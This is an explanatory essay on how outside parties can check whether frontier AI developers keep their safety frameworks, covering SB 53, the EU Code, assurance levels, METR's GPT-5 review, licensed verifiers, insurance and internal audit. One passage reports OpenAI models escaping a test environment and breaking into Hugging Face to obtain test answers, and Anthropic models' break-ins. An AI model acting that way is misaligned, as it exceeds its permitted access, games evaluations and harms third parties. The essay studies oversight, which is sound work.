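Suppose a developer's framework promises that nobody will copy the weights of a dangerous model without approval from two managers. An official can confirm in minutes that the published document contains this promise. To find out whether the company keeps it, the official would have to compare the log of copies with the approvals. If 1% of the logged copies lacked a second approval, a random sample of a few hundred would probably reveal it. The official would also need evidence that the log was complete, since an employee who breaks the rule might avoid the logged system.

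SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, but it does not provide for inspectors to check the developer's logs. California's attorney general would have to learn of a breach from an employee, an accident or the developer itself. The law also gives developers a reason to avoid commitments that someone could prove false, such as "two managers approve every copy," and to make ones that are almost impossible to break, such as "we take appropriate measures to protect our models."

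The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to assess at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks and to send the result to the AI Office. Each company still assesses itself, though it risks a fine if it misleads the Office.

Incident reports also depend on the developer noticing the incident. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), an opinion article, points out that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only months later. It also describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In that case, Hugging Face noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it did too.

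SB 53 might not have required the developers to report such cases even if they had found them immediately. Its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, so a break-in at another company that injures nobody may not qualify.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, would have independent experts check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company:

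| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
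| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and cover all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Monitor the company continuously and rule out any significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This access can include a model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The cost also rises with access, from $300,000 or more to several million dollars a year.

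The proposal assesses whole companies because a model can cause harm before its release. An auditor who tests only the public version of a chatbot would learn nothing about a stronger model that employees use internally, or about whether a thief could copy its weights.

Audits at every level can quickly become outdated. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days, which is less than the length of a four-month audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests examining slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, monitoring fast-changing ones automatically, and adding reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse when they change.

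Levels are an improvement on a certificate marked only "audited", but the level can become another label. A company could advertise its AAL-1 audit to customers who don't know that the auditors relied heavily on what the company told them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from a larger market for audits.

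The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and describes developers as choosing the timing and depth. It acknowledges that reviews of a company's documents alone are limited because documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, not how they work in practice. It also says that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that the field lacks technical standards, which makes results hard to compare.

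### METR's review of GPT-5

METR's outside review of OpenAI's GPT-5, completed in August 2025, shows how much auditors still depend on a developer's word. METR examined whether the model could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and escaping human control, or by sabotaging its developers' work. METR had access to the model for about four weeks before release and could read its full written reasoning, which customers can't see.

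METR tested GPT-5 on software tasks and estimated that the model could complete half of those that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways, partly because its abilities were well below the level at which METR would expect such dangers.

METR could measure the model's performance directly but could not inspect its training, so it gave OpenAI a list of questions, including whether OpenAI had trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning misleading. OpenAI gave reassuring answers, and METR's conclusion depended on both those answers and its own measurements. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this, but readers can't tell what METR would have written without that condition.

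### Who should appoint the auditors

Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private organisations to check whether companies achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). Dean Ball, a policy researcher, compares the idea to bank supervision and has argued for a version that the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than government agencies do and can update their standards faster.

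AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the progress of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a developer in court but wouldn't fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, failed this session.

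The article's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs. A verifier known for strict audits could lose customers to a lenient one.

Even if every verifier is honest, differences in their judgments could help a developer get an inadequate safety plan approved. Suppose a state licenses five IVOs, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving such a plan. If a developer can consult all five in secret and publish only a favourable result, its chance of getting at least one approval is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, assuming the verifiers' errors are independent. If a regulator assigned one IVO at random, the chance would remain 20%.

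Licensing helps only if someone supervises the licence holders. SOC 2 auditors already need a licence and must follow independence rules. DeepDelver alleges that two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months and signed whatever Delve gave them. Delve says clients can choose their auditors. If the allegations are true, licensing and peer review failed to stop the practice.

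A legal duty to hire auditors doesn't guarantee good audits either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the audit reports on 19 of them and found significant difficulties in verifying the companies' transparency practices.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the present system is worse, because developers judge their own safety and decide what the public learns. They compare IVOs to the auditors of public companies, who are also private firms. The comparison is fair, but it also counts against their proposal, because public companies pay their financial auditors and some of those auditors have missed or tolerated serious fraud. Freedman runs Fathom, so he is defending his own organisation's proposal.

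*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the conflict of interest and proposes ways to reduce it. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire auditors. This would weaken the incentive to please a particular developer, although the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

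The alternative in AI Frontiers is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that covered a dangerous company at a low premium would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to investigate the company rather than rely on its statements. Freedman and Hadfield argue that independent verification has to come first, because insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment on which to base a price.

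Insurance also works less well for the largest disasters. An insurer with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than $10 billion, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a $20 billion accident from a $200 billion one. It could still inspect strictly for more ordinary risks, such as a break-in that costs another company $50 million. A law could combine the two ideas by requiring insurance and letting the insurer, instead of the developer, choose the verifier.

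### Internal audit

A developer can start checking whether it follows its own framework without waiting for any of these laws. It can use *internal audit*, a department or sometimes an outside contractor that examines how a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board of directors. Banks and publicly listed companies commonly have one. The EU Code doesn't require an internal audit department, but signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

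Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of internal audit:

| What auditors examine | Example | How quickly the result becomes outdated | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether filters block harmful answers | Quickly | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Whether the company controls access to weights | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether warnings reach someone who can stop a release | Slowly | Low | Low |

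Governance audits seem to be the cheapest kind because they use established methods and need few AI specialists, though this is a relative judgement and not based on measured costs. They could still settle some important questions. For example, if a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release, an auditor needs only an afternoon to compare the dates of the committee's decisions with the release dates.

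Internal auditors can also examine material a company would hesitate to show outsiders, such as unreleased models and security details. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal chief auditor could bring in outside specialists and give each only the access they need. This would help with model tests, since few companies have enough spare experts to run them.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the chief auditor is not fully independent. Even if she reports to the board, she works for the company, and a powerful founder may dominate the board. The public would usually see only the company's statement that an audit took place, so it would still be relying on a declaration. But the audit report would remain in the company's files. If it recorded that managers had released a model without the required approval, and the company then publicly claimed to have followed its framework, California's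 attorney general could use the report to show that the claim was not made in good faith.
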